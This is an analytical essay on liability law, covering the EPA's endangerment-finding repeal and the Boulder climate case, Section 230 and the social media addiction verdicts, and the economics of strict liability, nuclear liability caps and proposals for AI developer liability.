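On 12 February 2026 the EPA completed a rule repealing the 2009 endangerment finding and all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. According to Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding*, the agency argued mainly that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority to set vehicle standards to address global climate change. Harvard's Environmental & Energy Law Program summarises this as a claim that the Act covers only pollutants with immediate and direct local or regional effects. The EPA also argued that emissions from new American vehicles are too small to endanger anyone, and that regulating them is costly and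 futile.

The futility argument would excuse almost any polluter, because nearly every source of a global problem is small on its own. In 2007 the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument, noting that agencies usually deal with large problems step by step. The argument about authority is stronger, because the Court has since become less willing to let agencies find broad powers in old laws.

The EPA had also questioned climate science in its draft, using a report by five scientists whom the Department of Energy had recruited. A judge ruled in January 2026 that the department had broken the law requiring advisory committees to be open and balanced. The legal argument also appeals to opponents of regulation because, if the courts accept it, no future president can regulate greenhouse gases under the Act, whereas the next administration could reopen a dispute about the science.

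Seventeen health and environmental groups sued on 18 February, and 24 states and several cities and counties followed in March. Some of the challengers asked the EPA to reconsider, and parties asked the court to postpone its main briefing in the meantime. The court had not scheduled that briefing by mid-August, according to Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on a blog that supports the repeal. The EPA has meanwhile moved on to weakening the limits for power plants, as Earthjustice's *Trump's EPA Rolled Back the 'Endangerment Finding.' We're Taking Them to Court* (2026) reported in September.

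### A defence that relied on regulation

Repeal may have an effect that the industry does not want. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), states asked federal judges to limit power companies' emissions under federal common law, the rules that federal judges develop where Congress has not legislated. The Supreme Court held that these claims were *displaced* because Congress had given the job of regulating greenhouse gases to the EPA.

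The EPA now says that Congress never gave it the job of regulating greenhouse gas emissions. *EPA endangerment repeal could expose industry to legal blowback* (Chemnick and Clark, 2026) quotes the environmental lawyer Seth Jaffe as saying, "Be careful what you wish for." If the Supreme Court agrees with the agency, companies could lose the protection they won in 2011 against federal common-law suits over their emissions.

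Donald Kochan, a law professor at George Mason University, finds the idea that repeal would affect the climate suits "wholly unpersuasive". He argues that courts look at what Congress intended, and that an agency may have a power it chooses not to use. This argument would be decisive if the EPA had merely stopped regulating, because the 2011 ruling rested on the authority Congress delegated, not on how the agency used it. But the EPA denies that it has the authority at all. If a court upheld the repeal for that reason, it would be adopting the agency's view of what Congress intended.

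The EPA says the Clean Air Act still forbids states to set their own emission standards for new vehicles, whether or not federal standards exist. But that ban does not mention suits for damages, which are a separate concern. People who sue would still have to connect particular companies to particular harms, which is difficult when emissions come from all over the world. Jody Freeman of Harvard Law School told Chemnick and Clark that the worst result would be no sensible federal rules and a lot of chaotic litigation.

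### *Suncor v. Boulder*

The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and the Canadian oil company Suncor in 2018 for the past and future costs of heatwaves, wildfires, droughts and floods. They accuse the companies of selling fossil fuels at levels they knew would alter the climate while hiding or misrepresenting the danger. According to a guide to the case on Legal Planet, a blog by environmental law scholars, their claims include nuisance, trespass, unjust enrichment, conspiracy and breach of Colorado's consumer protection law.

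These are all state-law claims, which the 2011 ruling left open. Federal common law gives way once Congress has addressed a subject, but courts generally look for clearer evidence that Congress meant to exclude state law before finding it preempted. Colorado's Supreme Court voted five to two in May 2025 to let the case proceed. The companies appealed, and the U.S. Supreme Court took the case, *Suncor Energy, Inc. v. Commissioners of Boulder County* (2026), on 23 February 2026, five days after the EPA published its repeal. The Court also ordered both sides to argue whether it had jurisdiction yet, since no trial has taken place.

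At the hearing on 5 October, the companies' lawyer, Kannon Shanmugam, argued that both the Constitution and the Clean Air Act bar such suits. He warned that some 90,000 municipalities could otherwise make national and international energy policy by asking juries for catastrophic damages, according to ABC News' *Justices divided over climate change case and liability for oil producers* (2026). Boulder's lawyer, Kevin Russell, replied that the city wanted to recover its costs and was not trying to regulate anyone.

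The companies have a point about the economics, because paying damages in case after case would raise the price of fuel, much like a late and unpredictable carbon price. But most damages awards discourage the conduct they punish, and that alone has not ruled them out. Alejandro Camacho, a law professor who supports Boulder's position in the Legal Planet guide, cites *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee*. In that case the Supreme Court upheld punitive damages under state law against a nuclear company, even though it regarded nuclear safety as entirely a federal matter.

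The Trump administration sided with the companies. It told the Court in September 2025 that the Clean Air Act preempts Boulder's claims, according to Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Grants Certiorari in Boulder Climate Case*. Five months later, the EPA announced that the same Act gives it no power over greenhouse gases. At the hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch asked whether this meant that "nobody can sue at all". According to Roll Call's *State climate suits face skeptical Supreme Court* (2026), Sarah Harris, for the government, answered that Congress had already dealt with the issue in its renewable fuel standards, and that states may not fill a gap in an area of federal law. Those standards require suppliers to blend in fuels such as ethanol, but don't provide compensation for fires or floods.

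Justice Brett Kavanaugh seemed the most sympathetic to the companies and cited a "wall of precedent" that treats pollution crossing state borders as a federal matter. Chief Justice John Roberts worried that a win for Boulder would bring similar suits from every state, but noted that people can already sue someone who throws a rock across a state border and hits them. Justice Elena Kagan compared the case with earlier suits over tobacco and opioids. Shanmugam answered that those suits concerned more specific harm and did not involve air or water pollution. Justice Amy Coney Barrett called the companies' arguments "slippery" (Patteson, 2026, *Amy Coney Barrett calls oil companies' arguments 'slippery' in climate suit*).

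The Court may avoid the main question. *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* (Drugmand, 2026) reports that Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson, Sonia Sotomayor and Clarence Thomas all raised the issue of jurisdiction, and that Shanmugam conceded that the companies' only injury so far was their legal bills. Justice Samuel Alito, who owns shares in another oil company, has withdrawn from the case. A four-to-four tie would let Boulder's case continue in Colorado, as would a ruling that the appeal came too early.

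The Court had not ruled by early December 2026 and will probably do so by the end of June. *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026) reports that more than two dozen similar claims could depend on the result. In September, before any ruling, Republicans in Congress introduced bills to protect fossil fuel companies from climate suits. If passed, the bills would make it unnecessary to infer Congress's intent from a 1970 law.

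## Legal immunity for online platforms and its erosion

The bills to shield fossil fuel companies came after cities had begun to sue them, but Congress protected online platforms in 1996, before Google, Facebook or YouTube existed. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Congress wanted the industry to grow. Section 230's first stated aim is "to promote the continued development of the Internet", and another is to keep the market for online services free of federal and state regulation.

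Immunity costs the Treasury nothing. People who suffer harm and cannot sue bear the cost instead, much as people who breathe coal smoke do.

### What Section 230 does

Two New York cases had made it legally riskier for an online service to screen its content than to leave it unreviewed. In 1991 a federal judge held that CompuServe, which did not review what it carried, was not liable for a defamatory newsletter it knew nothing about. In 1995 a state judge held that Prodigy could be liable for a user's message, like a newspaper, because it screened its message boards.

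Congress removed that risk with two rules. Nobody may treat an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided, and a service that removes objectionable material in good faith is not liable for removing it. Exceptions include federal crimes and copyright.

The courts soon read the first rule broadly. In April 1995, days after the Oklahoma City bombing, an anonymous America Online (AOL) user advertised T-shirts that mocked the victims and listed the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with the shirts. Zeran received death threats and, at one point, an abusive call about every two minutes. AOL removed the first ad, but more appeared, and Zeran sued the company for acting too slowly.

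In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected AOL from liability for defamatory messages even if it knew about them. Zeran had argued that AOL was like a bookseller, who can be liable for selling a book he knows is defamatory, because it had known about the messages since his first complaint. The judges reasoned that if a complaint were enough to create liability, a company with millions of messages would delete whatever anyone complained about. Their prediction was fair, but the ruling also gave platforms no legal reason to act on harms they knew about.

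Other courts extended the immunity to claims that a platform lacked adequate safety measures. In 2008 an appeals court rejected a negligence suit against MySpace by the mother of a girl who had joined at 13 by claiming to be 18. The girl said that a man she met through the site had assaulted her, and her mother argued that MySpace should have checked ages. In 2019 another court dismissed Matthew Herrick's suit against the dating app Grindr. His former boyfriend had used fake profiles to send more than a thousand men to Herrick's home and workplace, and Herrick argued that the app was a badly designed product because it had no effective way to stop an impersonator.

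### Suing over design

The design argument succeeded two years later in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Three young men had died in a car crash in Wisconsin in 2017, shortly after one of them opened a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. Their parents said the filter encouraged reckless driving. An appeals court let them sue because manufacturers have a duty to design reasonably safe products, and Snap could have met that duty without changing or removing any user's messages.

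Families and school districts then filed thousands of suits applying the argument to compulsive use. In 2023 Carolyn Kuhl, the judge handling the California state cases, dismissed the strict product liability claims but let the negligence claims go ahead, so plaintiffs would have to show that the companies had been careless.

A month later Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge handling the federal cases, went through the platforms feature by feature. She allowed claims about weak parental controls and age checks but held that Section 230 barred claims that endless feeds and recommendation algorithms were defective designs. Judges might differ on endless feeds because a 20-post limit would treat a recipe and a diet tip alike, which makes it look like a design choice, but deciding how much to print is also part of a publisher's job.

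### *K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube*

The first of these addiction cases to reach a jury concerned a woman known in court as K.G.M., or Kaley, who was 20 at the time. She had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. She sued TikTok, Snap, Google's YouTube and Instagram's owner, Meta. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial.

According to Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026), the features at issue included autoplay, infinite scroll, notifications and algorithmic recommendations. Kaley testified that she felt worse when away from social media, even though cyberbullying there had upset her. Huamani and Ortutay report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026) that Section 230 required jurors to disregard the content of the posts and videos she had seen.

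Kaley had to prove only that the companies' negligence had been a "substantial factor" in her illness, not that the platforms were its only cause. Meta pointed to her turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had named social media as the cause. YouTube compared itself to television and produced data showing that she had spent about a minute a day on its short videos, the part of the service with infinite scroll.

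On 25 March 2026 the jury found both companies negligent in designing their platforms. It also found that they knew, in effect, that their products were likely to be dangerous to minors, and that they had not adequately warned of the danger. California requires nine of twelve jurors to agree. The vote was 10 to 2 on negligence and harm, and 9 to 3 on the damages and how to divide them.

The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta and 30% from YouTube. It then found that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, and added $3 million in punitive damages, split the same way. Meta's share of the total is $4.2 million. Schuettler (2026), in *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, reports that Meta's revenue last year was more than $200 billion, so the company takes in $4.2 million in about 11 minutes. The number of other claims matters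 far more to Meta, since 3,000 awards of $6 million would total $18 billion.

Kuhl refused on 9 June to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July, and YouTube filed one six days later. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) notes that the defence objected many times during the trial that questions were straying into content, so the appeals will probably depend at least partly on Section 230.

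Some critics of the companies also dislike the verdict. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) calls Meta "a terrible company" but warns people to understand what they are cheering for. The legal theory does have a weak point, because a jury told to ignore the posts has to judge the features without the thing that makes them compelling. Hardly anyone would scroll for hours through posts that bored them. But a company can test a feature such as autoplay by switching it off for some users without changing the videos, and any change in viewing time would then be due to the feature.

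### New Mexico and the settlements

New Mexico avoided much of the difficulty posed by Section 230 by suing over what Meta itself had said and done. The law covers other people's statements, not a company's own assurances to parents that its product is safe. On 24 March, the day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had made misleading statements and had unfairly exploited children's inexperience. Agraz (2026), in *Meta Ordered to Pay $375 Million in New Mexico Child Safety Case*, explains that the $375 million penalty represents 75,000 violations at $5,000 each, the maximum under state law. The total was less than a fifth of what prosecutors had sought, according to Newsday.

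KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico* reported that in August a judge in the same case ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million into a fund for teenagers' mental health. He also ordered new safeguards for children and compared Meta's platforms to factories, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). Meta is contesting the jury's verdict. A separate New Mexico case about data privacy led to a $25 billion penalty in October. Schuettler reports that jurors had counted more than 43 million violations, that Meta expects to win on appeal, and that its share price rose that day.

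The largest child-safety case ended without a verdict when Meta settled on 26 August, during a trial in Oakland, California. Nearly every other state had sued the company. The American Enterprise Institute's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) puts the potential cost at about $18 billion, including a separate agreement with Texas. New Mexico and Florida did not join the settlement.

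Unusually, the settlement restricts the activity level. It limits teenagers to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined and blocks both apps between midnight and 6 a.m. The Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Weiser announces historic settlement with Meta Platforms* (2026) calls the two-hour limit a "hard cap". Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) describes it as a default that teenagers can turn off with a parent's permission, and says direct messages do not count towards it. Independent auditors will check whether the measures work.

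Meta will pay about $5.3 billion of the total only if YouTube and TikTok pay matching sums and introduce a one-hour daily limit, night-time blocks and age checks. Meta says this is because teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. The argument plainly serves Meta's interest, but it is also true, and it helps to explain why no platform had imposed a strict limit alone. If Meta's rivals adopt comparable terms, the daily limit falls to an hour on each platform.

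Other defendants have also settled. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that the next two teenagers chosen for test trials settled or dropped their claims, and that the first school district chosen settled with all the companies. Jury selection for a second Los Angeles trial, with two teenage plaintiffs, began on 28 October. Meta settled with the remaining plaintiff two days later, and Snap settled with both on 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026).

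### Whether social media harms young people

A jury can decide that a product was a substantial factor in one person's illness while scientists disagree about its effect on millions. Teenagers who use social media heavily are more often depressed. Scrolling may make them unhappy, unhappy teenagers may scroll more, or something else, such as loneliness or trouble at home, may cause both.

Experiments can separate these explanations. Before the American election of 2020, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid about 20,000 Facebook users and 15,000 Instagram users to stop using one of the two platforms. They randomly assigned some to stay off for six weeks and the others for only the first week, then compared the groups on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. Their 2025 paper, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, reported that leaving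 Facebook improved the index by 0.060 standard deviations and leaving Instagram by 0.041.

These effects are small. If scores follow a bell curve, an improvement of 0.041 standard deviations moves someone from the 50th percentile to just under the 52nd. The Instagram effect seemed to come mainly from women under 25, which fits the worry about girls, but the researchers treated that finding as exploratory. All the participants were adults, and many will have spent some of the time they saved on other apps.

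An experiment of this kind may also miss part of the harm. A girl who quits Instagram by herself may feel excluded because her friends are still there, which wouldn't happen if her whole class quit. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin came closer to measuring the effect on a whole group by studying Facebook's early years, when it opened to one American college after another. They found that its arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. But Facebook in 2005 had no infinite scroll, and hardly anyone used it on a phone.

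Reviewers interpret this kind of evidence differently. In 2019, the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whose book *The Anxious Generation* (2024) blames phones and social media for a sharp rise in teenage depression, objects that such averages mix television with Instagram and boys with girls. In 2024, the psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 experiments and found no effect distinguishable from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch replied that some of those experiments lasted a day or less, and that people who give up a habit often feel worse before they feel better.

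Two official reviews in 2023 differed partly over the burden of proof. The US Surgeon General warned that there was not enough evidence to call social media sufficiently safe for children. A committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found that research did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. Both statements can be true, and a drug with this record would be kept off the market, but social media remains available because it is legal by default.

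A small average effect can also hide serious harm to some people. If a platform made 2% of teenagers worse off by one standard deviation and did not affect the rest, the average would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations, which most experiments would miss. In a country with 20 million teenagers, though, 400,000 would be much worse off. The average could also hide large benefits, for instance to isolated teenagers who find friends online.

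### Australia's minimum age

Australia acted while researchers still disagreed. Since 10 December 2025, platforms there have had to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from holding accounts. Companies that fail to do so risk fines of up to A$49.5 million, while children and their parents face no penalty. American plaintiffs attack particular features, whereas the Australian government wants under-16s to stop using the platforms entirely, at least with accounts.

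Australia's social media ban has not come close to keeping teenagers off social media. The country's internet regulator, eSafety, found that more than eight in ten teenagers were still on social media three months after the law took effect. Account ownership had fallen only from 52% to 42%, as Reuters' *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) reported. Meta removed 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts in the first year, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026), but deleted accounts are a poor measure of use because a teenager can open another one.

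According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2026), the regulator also found that most children aged 10 to 15 used the platforms as often as before, and that their parents now knew less about this use. The regulator blamed the companies for ineffective age checks. Some children seem to be watching without their own accounts, which could leave them without the protections on teenagers' accounts.

A later survey in *JAMA Pediatrics* supports the same conclusion. Of 136 Australians aged 14 and 15, 57 had lost an account and 60 had been asked to verify their age, but 105 had kept or created at least one account, according to Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026). Their daily use in July 2026 was similar to that of a group surveyed in February 2024, though the sample is too small to rule out a modest change.

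iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) reported that the government compares the law to a minimum drinking age. Teenagers drink despite those laws too, and an age limit may work mainly by delaying the start. A 15-year-old who already has an account and hundreds of friends online is the hardest to keep off, so the habits of children who are now 9 or 10 will be a better test. Australia could also have shown what happens when a whole class leaves social media together, but too few teenagers have left.

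### What immunity bought, and what it hid

Section 230 greatly helped sites that depend on strangers' contributions, such as Wikipedia, review sites and small hobby forums, which could hardly afford a lawyer for every complaint. Congress made an exception for sex trafficking in 2018, and its effects suggest what might have happened without Section 230. Craigslist closed its personal ads in the United States within days of the vote, and most of the people who lost them had nothing to do with trafficking. By early 2021, federal prosecutors had used the 2018 law's main new criminal offence only once.

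A narrower immunity might have allowed most of the same growth. American copyright law generally protects a website only if it removes infringing material after a complaint, and YouTube grew into one of the world's largest sites under that rule. Some people abuse the system to get lawful videos removed, as the judges in *Zeran* predicted, but YouTube's growth shows that an industry can survive a duty to respond to complaints.

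The delay before the first jury verdict on addictive design is better measured from the MySpace case, in which a court had dismissed a parent's complaint about missing age checks by 2008. Counting the thirty years from the Act overstates the delay, since Instagram dates only from 2010, when Kaley was a small child. Children who joined MySpace at 13 were past 30 when a jury first considered a claim of this kind. In the meantime, the industry had built its business on holding young people's attention.

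Dismissing a suit early also keeps evidence hidden. Once a case gets past the first stage, a court can make a company hand over its internal documents, a process called discovery. At Kaley's trial, jurors saw that YouTube had set a "Big Hairy Audacious Goal" of more than a billion hours of daily viewing by the end of 2016. Before these suits, the public had to rely largely on leaks, such as the Meta research that a former employee, Frances Haugen, made public in 2021.

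In a court filing unsealed in November 2025, plaintiffs said that Meta ran its own deactivation study in 2020 and found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta says it ended the project because the method was flawed, which is possible, since participants knew they had left Facebook and may have expected to feel better. Outside researchers could have judged the method if they had seen the study in 2020, when they were using much poorer data to debate whether social media harms mental health.

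Unlike drug companies, platforms did not need permission to launch, and for years they could usually end a lawsuit before discovery, so neither regulators nor courts routinely saw what the companies knew. Proposals to limit the liability of AI developers could similarly keep what developers know hidden, unless they require disclosure in some other way. Settlements can have the same effect. The platform companies have settled every later test case that came close to a verdict, and much of what their lawyers handed over may never be public.

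## Liability for an activity that the law wants to encourage

Section 230 shields online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post, but few industries have such broad immunity. A company usually has to pay for some of the harm it causes, and legislators and judges who want its industry to grow can reduce the amount. They can require victims to prove carelessness, count the industry's usefulness in its favour or cap total damages. Victims or taxpayers bear whatever the company does not pay.

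### What a careful company pays

A careful company owes nothing for its accidents under negligence but still pays for them under strict liability. Suppose an activity earns a company $10 million a year and, without precautions, causes $12 million of expected harm to neighbours (the cost of each possible accident multiplied by its probability). Precautions costing $3 million would reduce the expected harm to $8 million.

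The precautions are worth buying because they prevent $4 million of harm for $3 million. But even with them, the activity leaves society $1 million a year worse off (10 − 3 − 8 = −1). The company's earnings depend on the liability rule.

| Rule | Company's gain without precautions ($ million) | Company's gain with precautions ($ million) | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 10 | 7 | Operates carelessly |
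| Negligence | −2 | 7 | Operates carefully |
| Strict liability | −2 | −1 | Stops |

Under a negligence rule, the company takes care but can still earn $7 million from an activity that does more harm than good, and only strict liability gives it a reason to stop.

People can do most activities more or less often. In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, Shavell (2002) gives the example of a risky activity that requires care costing 3 each time and still causes expected harm of 10. The person's total benefit is 40 from doing it once, 60 from doing it twice, 69 from three times and 71 from four. The third time adds only 9 in benefit, which is less than the 13 it costs in care and expected harm, so doing it twice is best for society.

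A strictly liable person stops after two. Under negligence, a careful person ignores the harm and goes on to a third, because 9 is more than 3. With no liability, the person takes no care and goes on to a fourth. Shavell adds that the difference between strict liability and negligence is small for most everyday activities, such as mowing a lawn, but matters for activities that remain dangerous even when people do them carefully, such as blasting.

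Strict liability also encourages precautions that a court would never hear about. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, imagines a construction firm with an old crane. Under negligence, the firm might keep it, knowing that an injured passer-by would struggle to prove that it needed replacing. A strictly liable firm would pay for the accident even without that proof, so it has a reason to buy a safer crane.

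Negligence works better than strict liability when victims can avoid harm by cutting back on a risky activity. Cyclists who expect full compensation may ride too often on dangerous roads. Under negligence, they bear their own losses from accidents that careful drivers cause, which gives them a reason to ride there less. This advantage matters little for a reactor accident or an engineered virus, because most victims could hardly have avoided the harm.

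### Usefulness as a defence

American judges apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities. Their best-known guide has been section 520 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of accident law. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, published the final version in 1977. Section 520 lists six factors for a court to weigh. Three concern the danger: how likely harm is, how serious it would be, and whether reasonable care can remove the risk. The others are how common the activity is, whether it suits its location, and the "extent to which its value to the community is outweighed by its dangerous attributes".

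A judge who applies the last factor may excuse an industry from paying for accidents because it is useful. But useful industries are the ones that can best afford to pay. If the company in the first example earned $20 million instead of $10 million, it could take precautions, compensate everyone it harmed and still keep $9 million.

William Prosser, who drafted the section, told the Institute in 1964 that he would happily have dropped the factor but could not because of the case law. Courts had exempted coal mines in Pennsylvania and oil wells in Texas from strict liability because their communities depended on them. Page Keeton, another law professor, objected that the whole reason for strict liability was to make socially desirable businesses pay for the injuries they caused. The members kept the factor on a voice vote.

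In 1934 Rhode Island's highest court refused to compensate a farm owner who had lost 136 hogs and 700 hens after a neighbouring oil refinery contaminated the farm's groundwater. The court noted that the refinery made one of the prime necessities of modern life. In 1977 the Washington Supreme Court took the opposite view after a neighbour's pesticide spoiled organic farmers' crops. It accepted that pesticides were valuable but held that the people who profited from them should pay for the damage.

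Judges have rarely decided a case on the value factor. They mostly ask whether reasonable care could remove the danger, and if it could, they apply negligence. The Institute's 2010 Restatement (Third) dropped the value factor but still requires that the activity be uncommon.

Shavell thinks it is a mistake to limit strict liability to uncommon activities, because the limit exempts driving, hunting and other activities that do a great deal of harm because so many people take part. He found no other country that limits strict liability in this way. An activity that only one company carries out can still count as common if it is pervasive in the community, as supplying gas through pipes is. An industry therefore becomes harder to hold strictly liable as it succeeds. Only a few companies train frontier AI models, but they could argue that their products are already as pervasive as gas pipes.

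### Nineteenth-century industry

The historian Morton Horwitz argued in 1977 that American judges had subsidised industry on purpose. On his account, they reshaped the law between 1780 and 1860 to favour commerce and entrepreneurs over farmers, workers and consumers. Wahl (2002), in *Twice-Told Tales*, quotes Horwitz's conclusion that the burden of growth therefore fell on "the weakest and least active elements in the population". In accident law, Horwitz and others argued that courts had replaced strict liability with a weak form of negligence so that young industries could grow.

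The law professor Gary Schwartz tested this by reading every nineteenth-century accident opinion of the highest courts in New Hampshire and California, then those of South Carolina, Maryland and Delaware up to 1860. According to Rabin (2002), in *The Torts History Scholarship of Gary Schwartz*, he found little sign of an earlier general rule of strict liability that judges could have abandoned. He also found that judges took negligence seriously and were reluctant to throw out claims by ruling that victims had been careless themselves.

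Schwartz acknowledged that injured workers were an important exception, because they usually lost if the employer could show that they had accepted the risk, been careless or been hurt by a fellow employee's mistake. Rabin finds Schwartz's reading of the cases persuasive on the whole, but thinks he gave too little weight to other rules under which companies owed victims no duty of care, or only a limited one. The opinions of a state's highest court also provide little evidence about claims that people settled or never brought.

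Wahl, an economist, concludes that Horwitz described the earlier law inaccurately and did not show that judges had agreed on such a plan. But an industry can receive a subsidy that nobody planned. Even if Schwartz is right that judges enforced the negligence rule firmly, careful railways did not pay for the accidents that care could not prevent. As in Shavell's example, they would have had a reason to run more trains than if they had borne the full cost.

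Between 1911 and 1920, most American states replaced employers' legal defences against injury claims with workers' compensation. Employers have since paid for workplace injuries regardless of fault, usually through compulsory insurance. In return, the law limits what each worker can claim. Manufacturing kept growing under this system, so strict liability need not stop an industry from expanding, at least when the payments are limited and predictable.

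### When liability discourages useful work

If a company collects all the benefit of an activity, strict liability stops the activity only when the harm is greater than the benefit. Many people worry that strict liability would discourage useful activities, but Shavell rejects this as a reason to exempt common activities from it.

The worry is stronger when other people get part of the benefit. Suppose the activity in the first example also brings $4 million a year to outsiders who pay nothing for it. Society now gains $3 million a year if the company takes precautions, but a strictly liable company would still lose $1 million and stop. Immunity would keep it running without precautions, for a social gain of only $2 million. A government could do better by keeping strict liability and paying the company $4 million, since the company would then stay open and take precautions. A negligence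 rule would give the same result here at no cost to the government, but it would also protect activities that bring outsiders no benefit.

Vaccinating a child also protects others, but manufacturers earn little from each dose. In the 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine drove some manufacturers out of the American market, and officials feared shortages. Congress responded in 1986 with an act that made it harder to sue manufacturers and created a fund to compensate injured children without requiring proof of fault. Buyers pay for the fund through a tax of 75 cents a dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. Unlike Section 230, the act gave people another way to get compensation when it restricted their right to sue.

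Companies also have reason to fear paying for harm they did not cause. Juries make mistakes, and even a successful defence can cost millions. Both arguments deserve weight for AI, which may help with medicine and science in ways its developers can't charge for. But they are better arguments for predictable damages and public funding of valuable uses than for immunity.

### The Price-Anderson Act

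Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because the nuclear industry would not invest without a limit on what an accident could cost it. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the Act's two layers of cover. Each plant site must first have $500 million of private insurance, the most that insurers will sell. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. With a possible 5% surcharge, the two layers total about $16.3 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress would decide whether to pay more.

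The Act also helps victims. After a severe release of radiation, operators must give up most of their legal defences, which makes their liability close to strict. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurance adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. No American accident has yet exceeded the first layer.

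A larger accident could easily exhaust both layers. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that the Fukushima accident did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. Three reactors released radiation there. Compensation for a similar accident at one American site would be limited to $47.8 billion, because the second layer would apply to each reactor separately. Victims might also wait years for the money, because no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year. At that rate, collecting the full amount for one accident would take almost seven years.

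Small reactors get more generous treatment. Owners of reactors below 100 megawatts do not contribute to the second layer and need between $4.5 million and $74 million of insurance. The federal government pays for damage above that, up to a total of $560 million. A single policy of up to $74 million would cover a plant with six of the 77-megawatt reactors designed by the American company NuScale.

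Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy, while supporters say that it guarantees compensation at little cost to taxpayers. Both are right. Without the cap, companies would have to buy more insurance, if anyone would sell it to them, or set more money aside. But a company that owned a single plant could hardly pay $16 billion, so its victims might well collect less under ordinary law. The Act was written for an infant industry, but Congress has extended it five times, most recently in 2024, and new reactors can now join until the end of 2065, more than a century after the arrangement began.

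### Harm that a company cannot pay for

A liability cap weakens a company's financial incentive to prevent the worst accidents. Suppose a plant has a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that would do $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, so a $50 million safeguard that removed the risk would be worth the money to society. But if the company can owe at most $16 billion, its expected liability is $16 million, and the safeguard costs about three times what it saves the company.

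A real reactor owner would save even less, because most of the $16 billion comes from other owners. After insurance, it would pay at most $166 million per reactor, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of paying that has an expected cost of $166,000. It would also lose the reactor, which is probably a better reason to be careful. The other owners also have a strong interest in preventing the accident. American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after Three Mile Island, and it inspects its members' plants.

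The same thing can happen without a cap. A company with $16 billion in assets cannot pay $100 billion, whatever a court orders. Economists call such a company *judgment-proof*, meaning that it cannot pay for all the harm it might cause, so liability does not fully deter it. If an accident would already bankrupt a company, making the accident ten times worse adds nothing to what its owners can lose.

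Strict liability can then encourage less care than negligence. Suppose a $10 million safeguard would halve the risk in the example. It would prevent $50 million of expected harm, but a strictly liable company with $16 billion would not buy it, because doing so would reduce the company's expected payments by only $8 million. Under negligence, the company would buy the safeguard if a court would regard it as reasonable care, because the company would then owe nothing and save the whole $16 million in expected payments. Negligence has this advantage only if the court knows afterwards which safeguards the company should have bought, and with a new technology, the developer may be the only one who knows.

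Legislators can also require companies to buy liability insurance. An insurer that can see which precautions a customer takes may charge careful customers less, so they save money before any accident happens. But the insurer must also be able to pay claims, and no insurer sells a single company $100 billion of cover.

### Proposals for AI

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil argues that the law should apply strict liability to developing frontier AI, as it does to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies two weaknesses in current American law: victims must prove negligence, and courts can rarely award large punitive damages.

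Strict liability would address the first weakness but would not ensure that developers could pay. In the same essay in Noema magazine, Weil considers an AI system that kills a million people. Compensation would bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance coverage, so the developer would have no financial reason to care whether the disaster were even larger.

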